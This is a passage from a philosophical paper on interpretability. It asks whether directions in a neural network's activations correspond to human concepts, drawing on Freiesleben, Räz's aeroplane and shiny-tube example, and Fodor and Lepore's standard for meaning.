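However, adversarial examples are evidence for M − H, and a network that uses unfamiliar textures can still have the concept of a panda. Freiesleben accepts that networks probably have some human concepts. He argues that networks trained for one task must learn something general because they adapt well to others, and he takes Kim and colleagues' tests with concept activation vectors as evidence that some of what they learn is human. He is most sceptical that single neurons store concepts. In one well-known study, the region where a neuron was active overlapped the region people had labelled by at most 30%, even in the best examples, and one network had 37 separate units for "airplane". This criticism has little force against premise 1, which is about directions, because a direction can combine all 37 units.

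Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that researchers usually specify a concept by giving examples of it, but many concepts can fit the same examples. This difficulty applies to directions as well. Räz suggests that a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an aeroplane. If every aeroplane in the test pictures is such a tube and nothing else is, a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Removing the direction from the network would affect both equally, so even Freiesleben's second condition can't distinguish them on those pictures.

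Räz thinks networks learn real relations between concepts, so he doesn't conclude that they have no concepts. For example, a network trained to recognise airfields and hangars also developed a detector for aeroplanes. He recommends combining several methods and using artificial pictures, such as one of a shiny tube that isn't an aeroplane. Each picture rules out some other explanations of what the detector responds to, though never all of them. People also learn words from limited examples, so this difficulty isn't unique to machines.

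How much the difficulty matters depends on what the embedding has to preserve. If it only has to give different human concept states different activations, the tube detector is good enough as long as aeroplanes and tubes occur together. Fodor and Lepore set a stricter standard. They point out that being comatose on one's deathbed is very similar to being dead, but a theory of meaning that doesn't distinguish them gets the truth of "Nixon is dead" wrong. By their standard, a direction that responds to both conditions is similar to the human concept of death but isn't its counterpart.
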